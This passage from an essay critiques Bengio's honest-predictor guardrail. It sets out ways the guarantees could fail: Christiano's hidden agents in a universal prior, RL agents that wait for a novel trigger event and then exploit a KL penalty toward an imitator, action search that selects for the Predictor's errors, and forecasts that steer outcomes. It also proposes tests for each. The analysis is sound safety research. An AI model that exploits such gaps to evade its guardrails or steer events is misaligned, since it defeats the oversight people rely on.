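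Part of this can be tested. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking Predictors of similar accuracy and checking whether anything that affects training, such as gradient size, correlates with a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If it does, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. The ability to plan is an obvious possible link, since it improves prediction and would also help an inner optimiser.

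### Agents inside the prior

Christiano has also argued that even perfect Bayesian reasoning could go wrong. A universal prior considers every computer program that could have produced the data, and halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output the right data until a crucial moment, and whatever suited them after that.

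Such a program could be shorter than an honest one, because the honest program has to describe our universe and pick out the right data stream within it. Say the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the one containing agents takes 990. Both fit the data so far, so the second gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much probability. If the honest program predicts a 5% risk of an outbreak at the waterworks and the other predicts none, the weighted average is about 0.005%. A guardrail that allows risks of up to 1% would let the action through.

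Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If an explanation involving such an agent dominated the posterior, people could discover this by asking the system to explain its data. Bengio and colleagues also expect such an explanation to make the guardrail more cautious, since a system that assigns high probability to a malicious agent should predict that the agent will do harm.

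That reply works well when the agent is a character in the world, such as a hacker whose messages are in the data. It works less well for Christiano's agents, who control what the hypothesis predicts, including its predictions of harm and perhaps its explanations. The theorem doesn't help either, because it relies on the posterior's own estimates to determine which Predictors are dangerous. If these agents had taken over the posterior, a Predictor that matched it exactly would count as safe, and more computing power would bring the system closer to the wrong answer.

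Bengio's 2024 rule for dependent data would do better here. The honest program still has about 0.1% of the probability, so with an α of 0.0005 the guardrail would keep it in the set, use its 5% estimate and refuse. But the rule would also be overcautious, as it was in the slot-machine experiment.

Christiano's scenario is very speculative, and no real network could simulate a universe full of people. A real network could still model some of its data as the work of a hidden agent, so developers have reason to test for that. But for any system that might exist soon, this is a weaker objection than drift in the meaning of "true".

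### Why staying close to an imitator may not restrain an agent

When companies apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which only predicts text. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to human writing so that it won't do anything people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. Bengio and his co-author Russell, two of the main advocates of probabilistic methods, have thus helped to demonstrate one of the limits of those methods.

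A Bayesian imitator has to allow for behaviour it has never seen. Suppose a careful employee would never delete the company's backups, but the imitator can't rule out deletion and gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that deletes them 0.5% of the time matches the imitator exactly, although it does something the employee would never do.

The main theorem is about new situations. Suppose 40 extra bits of code would turn a model of the careful employee into one that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. Both models have made the same predictions so far, so the imitator can't reject the altered one. It assigns the altered model about a trillionth (2⁻⁴⁰) of the original's probability.

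That is negligible as a prediction. But the agent can wait for the event and then act as the altered model would, and the total penalty is only about 40 bits, however long the agent keeps acting that way. If the developers allow an average drift of 0.01 bits per action over 10,000 actions, they allow a total of 100 bits, which is more than the agent needs.

More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

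They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model while penalising its distance from Mixtral, a model that only predicts text. Mixtral rarely gave a very low probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model learned to exploit this, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the part of the theory about imitators. It doesn't establish that the best ways of getting reward are simple, which the theory also assumes.

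Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but an exact version would need an impossible amount of computation, and they had no way to test an approximate one.

None of this makes a predictor dangerous by itself, since a hypothesis with a trillionth of the probability barely changes any answer. The danger arises when an agent seeks out the improbable behaviour. A company that used the Scientist AI's Predictor as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore lose much of the protection it hoped for.

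The theorem also suggests another way to estimate how rare dangerous Predictors are. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they roughly favour short programs. If that is right, and 40 bits were enough to turn an accurate Predictor into a dangerous one, the dangerous fraction might be around one in a trillion instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That fraction would still be reassuring if training increased it by a factor of no more than 1,000. But nobody knows how many bits a real network would need, and if 10 were enough, the fraction would be about one in 1,000.

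### When software acts on the predictions

A network that rates chess moves is a classifier. If a few lines of code play the highest-rated move, the result is a chess player, although the network has not changed. Critics conclude that the line between predictors and agents is much less sharp than Bengio suggests.

Prediction still differs from the pursuit of goals. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it will choose different ones if people change their defences. An honest predictor's answer depends on what is true, so it stays the same whatever people plan to do with it, except where the answer affects the outcome. People who only read the answers have not built an agent, but software that uses them to search for the action most likely to achieve a goal is an agent, even if every answer is honest.

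Bengio plans to build such software. He told Wiblin that developers can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answer to choose actions. The goals would then be in code that people can read, instead of hidden in a neural network. In his 2026 paper, the system can also consult databases or run simulations if this makes its answer to the current question more accurate.

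Searching for the best action makes rare errors matter more. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe. If the software considers 50,000 harmful plans that would serve the user's goal better than any safe plan, about five of them will pass the check, and the software will pick one. This can happen even if no component has a hidden goal. The theorem doesn't cover a search that selects for the Predictor's errors.

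Another criticism is that the guarantees assume what they should supply. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes this case against the 2024 harm bound, which requires the true theory to be on the system's list. To check that, people would have to establish that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what they wanted the guarantee for. (LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the note as machine-written, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.)

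The 2026 theorem has a similar weakness, because most of what a sceptic would dispute is in its assumption about how little training favours dangerous Predictors. People must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", though they think theirs needn't be perfect.

Every safety proof has assumptions, which should be easier to check than its conclusion. For an AI working in the open world, the 2024 assumption is no easier to check than the conclusion. The 2026 assumption is somewhat easier to check, because researchers can train many small Predictors and see what training favours.

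Even a sound guarantee would not cover misuse of the system. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such an accident.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would compare models of the same size, trained on the same data but by different methods. One group would learn by Bengio's method and another by ordinary next-word prediction. A third would start with next-word prediction and then receive rewards whenever its published forecasts came true. Researchers would compare the models at equal accuracy, since a weak model might fail to steer events only because it lacks the ability.

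Each model would then publish forecasts about simulated banks whose depositors react to the forecasts. Collapse would be the more predictable outcome in half of the simulations, and survival in the other half. A model with no stake in the result will make mistakes, but they shouldn't favor whichever outcome is more predictable. The rewarded models should push towards the more predictable outcome in both halves. If they didn't, the test would be too insensitive to support any conclusion about the other models.

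If Bengio's models steered as often as the rewarded ones, his central claim would be wrong. If they steered less, but increasingly as they became more accurate, the claim might hold for small models and fail for more capable ones. The best result for him would be that steering stays rare as accuracy grows. Even then, finding no steering in 3,000 trained models would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To support a much smaller figure, researchers would need to understand why steering is rare.

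A second test would address honesty. Researchers could invent a field of science in which all the experts share a false belief and a few scattered measurements contradict it. They would train models on the experts' papers and those measurements, and ask about cases that nobody in the data had measured. A model that gave the experts' answer, even though the measurements clearly favoured a different one, would be reporting what people say. If Bengio's guardrail relied on such a model, it would probably miss the same harms that people miss.
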